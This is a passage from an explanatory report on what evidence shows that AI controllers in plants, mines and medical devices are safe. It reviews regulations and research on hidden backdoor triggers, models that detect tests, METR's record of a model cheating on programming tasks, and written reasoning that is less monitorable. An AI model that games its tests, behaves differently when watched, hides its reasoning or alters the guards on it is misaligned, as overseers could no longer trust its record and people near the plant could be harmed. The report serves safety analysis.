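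Other mines have had trouble after losing communications. In February 2019, a driverless truck owned by the mining company Fortescue was reversing when its wireless connection failed, and it stopped correctly. According to a newspaper account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the connection returned, and the truck detected a parked truck behind it, stayed still for a time, and then reversed into it. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that something evidently had. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that after a driverless truck and an excavator collided at the Goonyella mine in Queensland, the state's inspectorate urged mines to review how they restart after communications outages. The chief inspector of coal mines said that the equipment had no defects.

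Fortescue reports more than 24.7 million kilometres of safe travel since 2012 (Lincoln Daily News, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*), but distance is a poor measure of how safely its trucks restart after an outage. Even if the fleet had gone through 500 outages in that time without an accident, the 3/n rule would only put the upper limit on the chance of an accident at each restart at about one in 170. A mine could learn more by causing outages deliberately, with nobody near the trucks.

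### Shutting down a plant and starting it again

Most manufacturing processes have a trip, so a safe state exists and equipment can reach it quickly. But a trip has to stop the right things. For example, two chemicals might react in a tank and give off heat while cooling water keeps the temperature at 80°C. A trip that cuts all power also stops the cooling, and any chemicals still in the tank go on reacting.

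Suppose the full reaction would heat the contents by 150°C without cooling, and the mixture starts to decompose violently at 120°C. If the cooling stops at 80°C with 20% of the reaction still to go, the temperature rises by 30 degrees to 110°C, which is safe. If 40% is still to go, it rises by 60 degrees to 140°C, and the tank may burst. So the trip should stop the feed but keep the cooling and stirring running, with a separate power supply for both.

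An AI controller can shrink this margin without changing the temperature readings. If it learns to save time by feeding the tank faster, more unreacted material builds up. The thermometer still shows 80°C as long as the cooling keeps up, but the plant no longer has a safe state to fall back on if the cooling fails. An engineer who anticipated this could calculate the amount of unreacted material from the feed and the heat removed, and set a threshold on it.

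Restarting a plant is also risky, as the start-up at Texas City showed. Suppose one restart in 5,000 leads to a serious accident. A monitor that shuts a plant down unnecessarily ten times a year then causes an average of one accident every 500 years, even if every shutdown goes perfectly. Whoever sets the thresholds has to weigh that risk against the accidents that automatic shutdown prevents. Where possible, it is better to move to an intermediate state, such as running the column slowly on a backup controller, so that the plant does not have to restart from cold.

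### People as the fallback

When no device can take over, a person has to, and some people do it badly because they are busy or taken by surprise. In June 2014, an employee in Western Australia was calibrating a driverless truck from its cab. He seems to have switched it to manual by accident, and he apparently did not know that he now had to drive it, although the controls were in front of him. Fifteen seconds after the switch, the truck drove up the bank beside the road.

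One control room worker quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues said controllers each supervise about 25 trucks on average, and called the work "relentless". A researcher who visited several control rooms saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. As a rough calculation, if each of 25 trucks needs four minutes of attention every two hours, the controller is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If the requests arrive at random, each waits about ten minutes on average before the controller can respond. A controller can deal with an emergency first, but only after recognising it among the other requests. Communications failures make this harder because they stop many trucks at once.

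Supervising fewer machines does not guarantee better attention. In 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator in New South Wales while a trainee, under instruction, was supervising three dozers from a remote station. Each dozer had four cameras, so there were 12 views to watch. The dozers could make up to 12 passes before an operator had to reconnect to them.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also list loss of manual skill among the ways automation can fail, though their review of incidents does not measure it. The danger is probably greatest where people who take over difficult work rely on memory and habit, as on a distillation column. Someone who has not run a process by hand for three years may still know what each valve does but have forgotten how quickly the column responds. Owners can prevent much of this with regular practice, in a simulator or by running the plant by hand on quiet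 days, but this reduces the savings that justified the AI.

Plans also have to allow for people running a plant by hand for weeks. The best figures on how long this might last come from surveys about cyberattacks, which can leave operators unable to trust a plant's automatic controllers. The *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 22% of organisations had had an incident in their industrial systems in the past year. Organisations contained 60% of the incidents within 48 hours, but nearly one in five took more than a month to fix. SANS surveyed more than 330 security professionals, so the last figure probably rests on about 15 cases, and a month of repairs does not always mean a month without automatic control.

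In an earlier edition of the survey, SANS reported that 56% of organisations had written and practised a plan for running with reduced or manual control during a cyber incident. Some of the other 44% could presumably manage anyway. Practising for an afternoon is much easier than running a plant by hand for a month. At Yokkaichi, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, a month of manual control would mean nearly 3,000 rounds of adjustments.

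## Whether a system behaves the same when it is watched

An owner whose AI has run a column well for a year, with working sensors and a practised fallback, will probably want to supervise it less. Operators might check it once a shift instead of once an hour, and engineers might widen its limits. Both changes rely on the assumption, made whenever an operating record is used to predict behaviour, that the behaviour seen so far is a fair sample of future behaviour.

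Drift can make an AI's observed behavior a poor guide to the rest of its behavior, but this can also happen when the underlying process stays the same. The AI may contain a hidden trigger, a rare input that makes it behave differently and that has not arrived yet. Or it may have adapted to the measurements, so that it does well on whatever people score and worse on the rest. More telemetry of the same kind helps little in either case.

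### A trigger that testing cannot find

Suppose a malicious supplier builds a controller that misbehaves only when the last two digits of each of its six sensor readings together form one particular 12-digit number. If those digits are effectively random and the controller takes readings every second, the number turns up by chance about once in 32,000 years. A year of telemetry would look the same with or without the trigger, but anyone who knows the number and can feed it to the controller can make it misbehave on any day.

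An engineer who suspected this could find the number by having a computer try every combination, which would take 12 days at a million combinations a second. With 30 sensors, the number would have 60 digits, and no computer could try them all. She might still find it by examining the program, if the program stores the number to recognise it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier without storing the secret needed to trigger it. The method uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key makes signatures and a public key only checks them. The trainer adds the checking step to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the classifier handles them as before. An input with a valid signature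 makes the classifier give whatever answer the trainer chose. The network contains only the public key, so even someone with a complete copy cannot feasibly produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing time and that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem applies to classifiers, such as a program that approves loans. A valve controller outputs a number, but the checking step could presumably override that too.

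Someone who inspected this network might notice the checking step, so Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that hides even the existence of a trigger from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The researchers prove that this works for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, and call it a proof of concept because most networks go through further training.

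The danger is probably less for a small controller than the theorem suggests. Common digital signatures are several hundred bits long, but six 16-bit readings hold only 96 bits. Sensor noise also scrambles the last digits, so an attacker would usually need access to the data between the sensors and the controller. An attacker with that access could falsify the readings directly. A controller with 300 inputs has much more room for a signature.

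Proofs about the network also help. If a verification tool correctly proves that the valve never opens beyond 40%, that limit holds even when the trigger is present. On a network with a hidden signature check, the tool would presumably run out of time before proving or disproving the limit, so an owner has reason to be suspicious if this happens with a small controller.

Retraining may not remove a trigger, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged. They suggest averaging the outputs over slightly altered inputs, which smooths out the effect of a trigger that depends on tiny changes. To use this defence, the owner needs to know roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who knows how much noise the owner adds can design a trigger that survives it.

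Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on attackers who tamper only with the labels in the training data. To plant a trigger this way, an attacker needs the training procedure to learn the trigger's rule from labelled examples. A defender with the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct the rule wherever the attack worked.

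This method does not cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct by tampering with the weights or the random numbers. It also requires examples of the trigger, which an owner with a clean operating record does not have. The method is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for deciding whether to trust a new controller.

### Controllers that fit the score

A narrow controller, like the one at Yokkaichi, turns readings into valve positions. If its weights are fixed and it uses no random numbers, the same sequence of readings gives the same output whether or not anyone is in the control room. Its inputs include nothing about the control room, which an engineer can confirm by listing them.

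Training can fit a controller to a flaw in its score. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) warns that a better reward score does not ensure a safe or robust controller. Suppose a laboratory tests a distillation column's product at eight every morning, and developers score the controller on those results and on the steam it saves. If the time of day is one of its inputs, training may produce a controller that makes pure product around eight, so that every laboratory result is good, but saves steam for the rest of the day by making less pure product.

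That controller learned the pattern because training rewarded it. It has no representation of the laboratory and no intention to deceive it. Testing at random times would expose the pattern. Removing the clock would help less than expected, because the outdoor temperature also roughly indicates the time.

A general-purpose model is harder to check. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text, some of which describes how people test AI. Developers can turn one into an agent by giving it a goal and tools. In a plant, its inputs might include alarm logs, maintenance notes and written instructions. Any of these could contain a clue that it is being tested, and no engineer could list all the clues in advance.

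### Language models in plants by late 2026

In the publicly described cases from late 2026, general-purpose models in working plants mostly advise people. The clearest examples of such models taking actions themselves come from simulators.

The closest case to a live plant run by agents is a proof of concept at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell (2026) says its system there makes "recommendations and automated decisions", with agents that actively manage abnormal conditions. Honeywell does not say whether the agents use a language model or which decisions need an operator's approval.

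Other projects are more cautious. A platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria includes NVIDIA's Nemotron models, but Trend's *Honeywell AI Platform targets $60M in annual benefits at Dangote Refinery* describes it as helping engineers make decisions. Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* reports that Emerson has added language-model agents to software for simulating processes and planning production, which is at least one step removed from directly controlling equipment. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports plans for agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions.

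Even some narrow models are still used only to advise people. At Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp, operators review the models' recommendations before adjusting anything, though the company is developing a way to send recommendations to the control system automatically, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence because they cover the cybersecurity of industrial systems, not process control. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), which was sponsored by sellers of security products, 5.0% of respondents were using AI agents for security work and another 16.2% were trying them out.

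Language models have done more in simulation. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) had several of them respond to abnormal conditions in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. They could change setpoints within limits, switch on prepared protective functions, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. They could not move valves directly, and a separate program checked each action before it was carried out.

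Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. The plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs under basic automatic control, while the main model, Claude Sonnet 5, kept it within its hard limits in all 39. An expert-designed controller and a fixed table of rules did equally well, so the result doesn't show that a plant needs a language model. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the right cause at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with two for the rule table.

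Language models also did poorly on some basic tasks. In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, agents supervised a simulated timber kiln whose moisture sensor slowly drifted. None of the models tested identified the fault, no alarm sounded, and the simulated timber was damaged, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. For an owner considering such an agent today, failures like this are probably a more pressing concern than whether the agent can tell it is being tested.

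### Telling a test from real use

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record from a test and one from real use, the model rates the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

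The ability partly depends on superficial clues. About 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations came from which AI had produced the conversation, mainly because of that AI's style. The benchmark also tests models only by asking them directly, so it doesn't measure whether a model considers the question without being asked or acts differently as a result.

Li and colleagues also cite figures from developers and outside testers on how often models mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can distinguish tests from real use without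 writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes and found this distinction in the internal signals of all six models it examined. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at telling tests from real use.

Some experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being watched affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness, and the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks changed. These experiments used language tasks, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a control room.

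### Scoring a model that breaks the rules

A model can also invalidate a measurement by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of programming tasks. The suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

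METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
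| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Better logging would not have resolved the difference, because someone had to decide what counted as doing the task.

METR was partly reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer recorded violations are nearly always good news with an ordinary pump controller, but with a model that can distinguish tests from real use, they may mean either that it behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. METR thinks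 evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out which.

### Written reasoning as a kind of telemetry

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they act. A plant owner could find this useful as extra telemetry. A valve position shows what a controller did, and the written reasoning might show why, for example that it misread an alarm.

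Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only if that reasoning reflects what determines the model's actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

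Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The overview doesn't say how much those flags depended on written reasoning. If they depended on it heavily, part of the improvement could be due to Astra's written reasoning being less revealing.

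Future designs may make a model's written reasoning even less useful for monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which data pass through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

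### From language models to a plant

None of these figures applies to a narrow controller that reads six sensors, because it writes no reasoning and its inputs contain no description of a test. The hidden trigger is the more relevant worry for such a controller, particularly if the owner bought the network from a supplier who will not share the weights.

For a general-purpose agent, the findings matter most when the evidence comes from a simulator. Suppose an owner runs 300 simulated emergencies and the agent responds safely to all of them. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on its chance of a dangerous response is one in 100. But if the agent recognised 80% of the emergencies as simulated and behaved better in those, only the other 60 are a fair sample, and the limit rises to one in 20. The owner does not know what percentage the agent recognised. Simulated plants are probably easy to recognise,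 because their readings are often smoother than real ones and their maintenance logs contain no complaints from staff.

If operators monitor the agent at all times with telemetry from the plant itself, only its behavior under monitoring matters, as long as the monitoring stays the same. This no longer holds when the owner uses the good record to justify removing the night operator or widening the limits, because the record contains no hours under the new arrangement. The owner can make such changes in small steps and start a new count of hours after each one, though this delays the savings.

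Cheating of the kind METR measured is also harder in a plant than in a programming test, provided that the agent cannot change the instruments. Software decides whether a program passes a test, and a model may find a fault in that software. The level in a tank depends on how much liquid is there, and a laboratory sample or a mass balance can check the instrument readings.

### Limits the AI cannot change

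People who rely on guards can reply that they don't need to settle any of these questions. The pressure vessel's trip acts the same way whether a software error, a planted trigger or an agent pursuing the wrong goal raised the pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque AI intractable, and argue that systems built around a language model cannot be assured without some external checking. They add that conventional software can check the results of some tasks that only AI can do. Checking that a pressure stays below a limit is easier than checking the results of most tasks.

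The reply holds only if the AI cannot alter the guard or its sensors. This is fairly easy to show for a narrow controller whose only output is one number sent to one valve. An agent with an account on the plant's computers can do whatever the account permits, which may include changing an alarm limit or recalibrating a transmitter. It could do harm this way without intending to. For example, if someone asks it to reduce nuisance alarms, it may raise a limit the guard depends on.

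Engineers can prevent this by giving the guard its own sensor, its own processor, and settings that a person can change only at the cabinet. Somebody then has to inspect the wiring and permissions, because telemetry can't show what an agent could change if it tried. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

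Alhazmi limits the agent's access by leaving valve movements out of its list of commands. But the agent and the program that checks its proposals use the same simulation, which has no information about the actual disturbance. If the simulation is wrong about the plant, the agent and the check may both be wrong, which is a good reason to keep an independent automatic shutdown as a backup.

A check can also be poorly matched to the process. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), Rosenthal had a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and rejected any target that would break one of nine limits. The gate intervened 590 times in the main set of runs. It corrected 318 harmful proposals, but 534 of the interventions came when the required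 purity was exactly at a safety limit, which left no room for normal operation. The gate also missed the start of some slow departures from safe operation, because no single proposal would have broken a limit within 30 minutes.

Where the guard and the trip are independent, ordinary telemetry becomes useful again, because activations are easy to count. Suppose a planted trigger makes the AI start driving the vessel to its trip point, and the owner disconnects the AI after three unexplained activations, without having to find the trigger. If the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance of an accident before the AI is disconnected is about 0.3%.

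## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

None of the official texts described here accepts monitoring as the only evidence that an AI can safely run a dangerous process. They all call for monitoring, but for different purposes. Industrial agencies want owners to use it to decide when a plant should stop relying on its AI, while medical regulators want to know whether a device they have already approved still works. The nearest thing to an exception is a route in IEC 61508 that lets a good operating record replace some of the evidence about how engineers designed a component.

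### The December 2025 guidance for plants

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with contributions from BP and several cybersecurity companies. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass-or-fail test, but it shows what these governments expect of a careful owner.

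The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which could mislead operators. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. That would be a serious defect in a safety trip that must open a valve every time the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

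"Almost certainly" is a little short of a ban, and it isn't clear which systems other than language models "AI such as" covers. The agencies don't object to the small pre-trained models in some local controllers, so this warning probably doesn't cover a narrow controller like the one at Yokkaichi, though the rest of the guidance still applies to it.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." An owner therefore can't blame an accident on the AI, or on a dashboard that showed nothing wrong. Since several companies may have built and installed the system, the agencies want the owner to agree with them in advance on who does what. They also want the AI's vendor to tell the owner about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and they want operators to be able to switch AI features off.

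Much of what regulators and standards call for comes before the plant produces any telemetry. The owner should first consider whether established technology would do the job. If not, operators should test the AI on equipment set aside for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the working plant. Yokogawa followed a similar order at Yokkaichi.

The agencies would also limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". This seems more likely to mean that a person must be able to intervene than that a person must approve every action. Where an AI is changing the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to create points at which a person can intervene. Requiring an operator to approve every valve movement would remove most of the benefit at Yokkaichi, because approving each movement would take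 about as much work as choosing it.

### Drift, thresholds and failsafes

Once the AI is running, the agencies want the owner to log its inputs and outputs and define a known good state for the plant, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. They warn that drift can reduce safety as well as output, and advise owners to set operating bounds to detect it.

Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. For the pressure vessel, a rule might return control to the old controller if the pressure stays more than 0.1 bar from its setpoint for ten minutes. The agencies leave the numbers to the owner and do not explain how to choose them. They do want owners to know how many false alarms to expect compared with real ones, which is sensible because false alarms add up quickly in a plant with 100 channels.

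The failsafe should return the process to conventional automation or manual control, so that an AI can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". The agencies say that adding an AI inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, and that the owner should add these to the existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The guidance sets no time limit for the fallback, so an owner could follow all of this advice and still have a fallback that takes 30 seconds in a process that becomes dangerous in 16.

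The worked example is also a fairly easy case. An AI predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the only harm listed is replacing equipment too early. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The agencies suggest monitoring this kind of system, which can read plant data but not change anything, with a statistical check for unusual predictions. These targets and this check would not help much with an AI that moves valves, where the owner needs to bound the rate of dangerous failures.

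The agencies recommend that owners continuously refine AI models with new plant data. This makes that bound harder to establish, because owners will never have a long record of any one version. The agencies also want owners to validate models in simulation before deployment, which provides some evidence for each new version, but only from the simulator.

### Guidance issued in 2026

The agencies that wrote about plants in 2025 have since published guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), published in May 2026 by Australia and its international partners, covers agents in critical infrastructure and defence. In its announcement, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. It listed continuous monitoring alongside strict control of privileges,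 identity management and human oversight.

NIST, the American standards institute, is planning a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes what the guide will cover. One of its examples is an AI that monitors a plant and is itself monitored for changes that take the plant outside "verified regions of validity". Suppose engineers have verified a system for outdoor temperatures from −5 to 35°C. At −9°C, the monitor would raise an alarm even if every output were still within its ordinary thresholds, because nobody has shown that the system works in such cold.

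This is a good use of telemetry, but someone has to do the verification first. Sheh and Stanley also mention fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles, verifiable performance guarantees for AI that keeps a system stable, and rigorous testing in general. Their note is two pages long and imposes no requirements. In April 2026, NIST was still inviting people to suggest use cases and point out gaps in existing guidance.

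NIST is also revising its main guide to securing industrial systems. When it asked for comments on the plan, it proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies, including AI and machine learning. It released the draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), in September, with comments open until 30 November. The draft's announcement mentions more advice on network monitoring but doesn't list AI among the changes. The guide is mainly about keeping intruders out, which is necessary for safety but doesn't show that a controller works.

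NIST also plans to revise its advice on incident response, monitoring and logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a workshop on the subject warned that failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, but these are for developers training and evaluating advanced models.

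### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

Most makers of safety equipment satisfy IEC 61508 by following its requirements for design and development. The standard also allows a component to qualify as "proven in use", for which the maker analyses the operating history of a specific configuration and argues that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the intended safety integrity level. The component must have a limited and clearly specified function, the earlier conditions of use must be close to the new ones, and the maker must have a reliable way of learning about failures.

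A pressure transmitter might qualify. Suppose 5,000 identical transmitters have each run for four years:

5,000 × 4 × 8,760 hours ≈ 175 million hours

If no transmitter has failed dangerously, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one failure in 58 million hours, which is within the SIL 3 band. But if customers report only half of all dangerous failures, the bound weakens to one in 29 million hours. If they replace failed transmitters without telling anyone, the record proves almost nothing.

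This is the closest any of these regimes comes to accepting a good record as enough, and it still requires more than telemetry. Somebody has to specify what the component does, compare the old and new operating conditions, and check how failures were reported. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are a warning against careless versions of this argument. A single column like the one at Yokkaichi could not qualify.

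An operating record is more useful for an ordinary controller backed by an independent trip. The owner still has to support the failure rate claimed for that controller, and IEC 61508 accepts operating experience from a similar application as one kind of evidence.

IEC 61508 contains little direct guidance on AI. Its tables of software techniques recommend against using AI to correct faults in systems at SIL 2 and above. That advice long predates today's learned controllers and covers only fault correction, so it does not settle whether a small verified network could ever be part of a safety trip.

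### The newer work on AI and functional safety

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the first international document devoted to this question. It covers three uses of AI. An engineer could put AI inside a safety function, for example by letting a neural network decide when the vessel's trip should act. She could let AI run the process and protect it with a safety function that contains no AI. Or she could use AI to design the safety function.

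An engineer who chooses the conventional safety function, as Winther and Fredriksen recommend, can use IEC 61508 much as before. ASTM F3269 covers a similar arrangement for aircraft. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods and risks but contains no requirements, so an owner cannot claim to comply with it as a valve maker can with IEC 61508.

ISO and the IEC are working on a stronger document, the technical specification TS 22440. Its proposed second part gives guidance on architectures and methods, including conventional safety functions around AI. The third part, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when a round of voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

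For now, an engineer has to combine a general safety standard that predates these controllers with a report that sets no pass mark. In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that international technical standards for AI were mostly designed for office and data systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

### Medical devices

The FDA calls an automated insulin pump a physiologic closed-loop control device because it measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment in response. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that such devices bring new kinds of risk because the patient becomes part of the control loop, and doctors and nurses may be less involved in responding when the patient's condition changes. A patient's body varies more from day to day than a pressure vessel does, because the patient may eat, sleep or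 catch an infection.

The FDA therefore asks for evidence before the device goes on sale. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) makes recommendations on design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling, which makers can use to support their applications. The recommendations are not legally binding, but a maker that does not follow them will need another way to persuade the FDA.

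Updates are a problem for the FDA, as they are for plant owners, because it approves one version of a device and the maker may want to retrain the AI next year. The maker can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a pump maker might get permission to retrain its glucose predictor on newer data if the new version makes at most as many dangerous errors as the old one on a fixed set of patient records. It could not use the plan to start delivering a second hormone.

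Such a plan partly solves the problem that each new version starts with no operating record, because the new version has passed a test that the regulator agreed to before anyone knew the result. But the test can miss failures. For example, if the patient records used in it contain no falsely low glucose readings, the new version could handle such readings worse than the old one and still pass.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request set no requirements, and it suggests that the agency had not yet settled on a method. The FDA already collects reports of injuries, as it did with the faulty glucose sensors, but it receives them only after the harm has happened, so they can't replace testing before sale.

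### The EU's AI Act and the nuclear regulators

Most of the guidance on AI described so far is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and it treats some safety components as high-risk AI, including those used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A chemical company's distillation column is not on that list, but AI in such a plant may still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate.

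Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and complete a conformity assessment. Providers of the infrastructure systems on the list can do this assessment themselves, so the evidence is less independent than the term suggests, though the authorities can ask to see it.

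The Act treats monitoring as a continuing duty in addition to the original evidence. The provider must collect data on how the system performs throughout its life, check that it still meets the requirements, and report serious incidents. None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

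In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper of principles for AI in nuclear applications. They want the amount of evidence to depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without a person. An AI that suggests which pipes to inspect first would need much less evidence than one that moves control rods. The regulators expect operators to keep monitoring an AI after it enters service, because its performance may get worse, but the existing nuclear safety requirements, including strict rules for control and safety equipment, still apply.

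### Whether the demands keep out useful systems

Evidence takes time to produce, and the delay can also hurt people. Suppose a new insulin controller would prevent ten episodes of severe low blood sugar a year for every 1,000 patients. If 50,000 patients wait two years while its maker completes more tests, they will suffer 1,000 episodes that it would have prevented. No incident report will connect those episodes with the delay, whereas a single death caused by the controller would bring an investigation. A regulator may therefore give the controller's risks too much weight relative to the harm from delay. London similarly criticizes doctors who reject accurate software because it doesn't explain its results.

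Regulators have partly answered this by making compliance easier. The FDA's plans for agreed changes save makers from repeating an application after every update. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that the agency's final guidance on closed-loop devices also included changes manufacturers had asked for, including more examples of the devices it covers. Sheh and Stanley say that the NIST guide should give infrastructure operators "increased confidence to deploy" AI. An owner who would otherwise avoid AI might use it once there is an agreed way to show that it is safe.

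Nobody knows whether the controller would prevent 1,000 episodes until somebody has tested it, and an untested one might cause 1,000 instead. This justifies tests of the benefit and the likely faults, but not every document a regulator might ask for.

The strength of the complaint depends on the system. An owner who adds AI to a column with a good independent trip has little to complain about, because the strictest evidence requirements apply to the trip, and engineers know how to meet them. The maker of a vehicle that navigates by camera has a much stronger case because, given Goodloe's point about specifications, the required evidence may be impossible to produce. Regulators can reply that such a vehicle should then operate only where people are kept out of its way. This may be practical in a mine, but on a public road it amounts to refusing permission to operate.

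| Regime | Is monitoring alone enough? | What else it asks for | What monitoring is for | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, AI in plants | No | Testing before use, a non-AI fallback, human responsibility | Detecting drift and deciding when to stop using the AI | Voluntary, published December 2025 |
| NIST, AI in critical infrastructure | No | Testing, verification and fail-safe operation | Checking that conditions stay within those verified | Concept note, April 2026 |
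| IEC 61508 | No, though "proven in use" relies heavily on the record | A specified function, similar conditions, reliable failure reports | Supporting a claimed failure rate | In use, with little on AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Sets no pass mark | Describes methods, including non-AI safety functions | No separate role in the stated scope | TR published 2024; part 3 of TS a draft in April 2026 |
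| FDA, closed-loop devices | No | Design evidence, laboratory tests, animal studies, labelling | Finding harm and loss of performance after approval | Non-binding guidance, 2023 |
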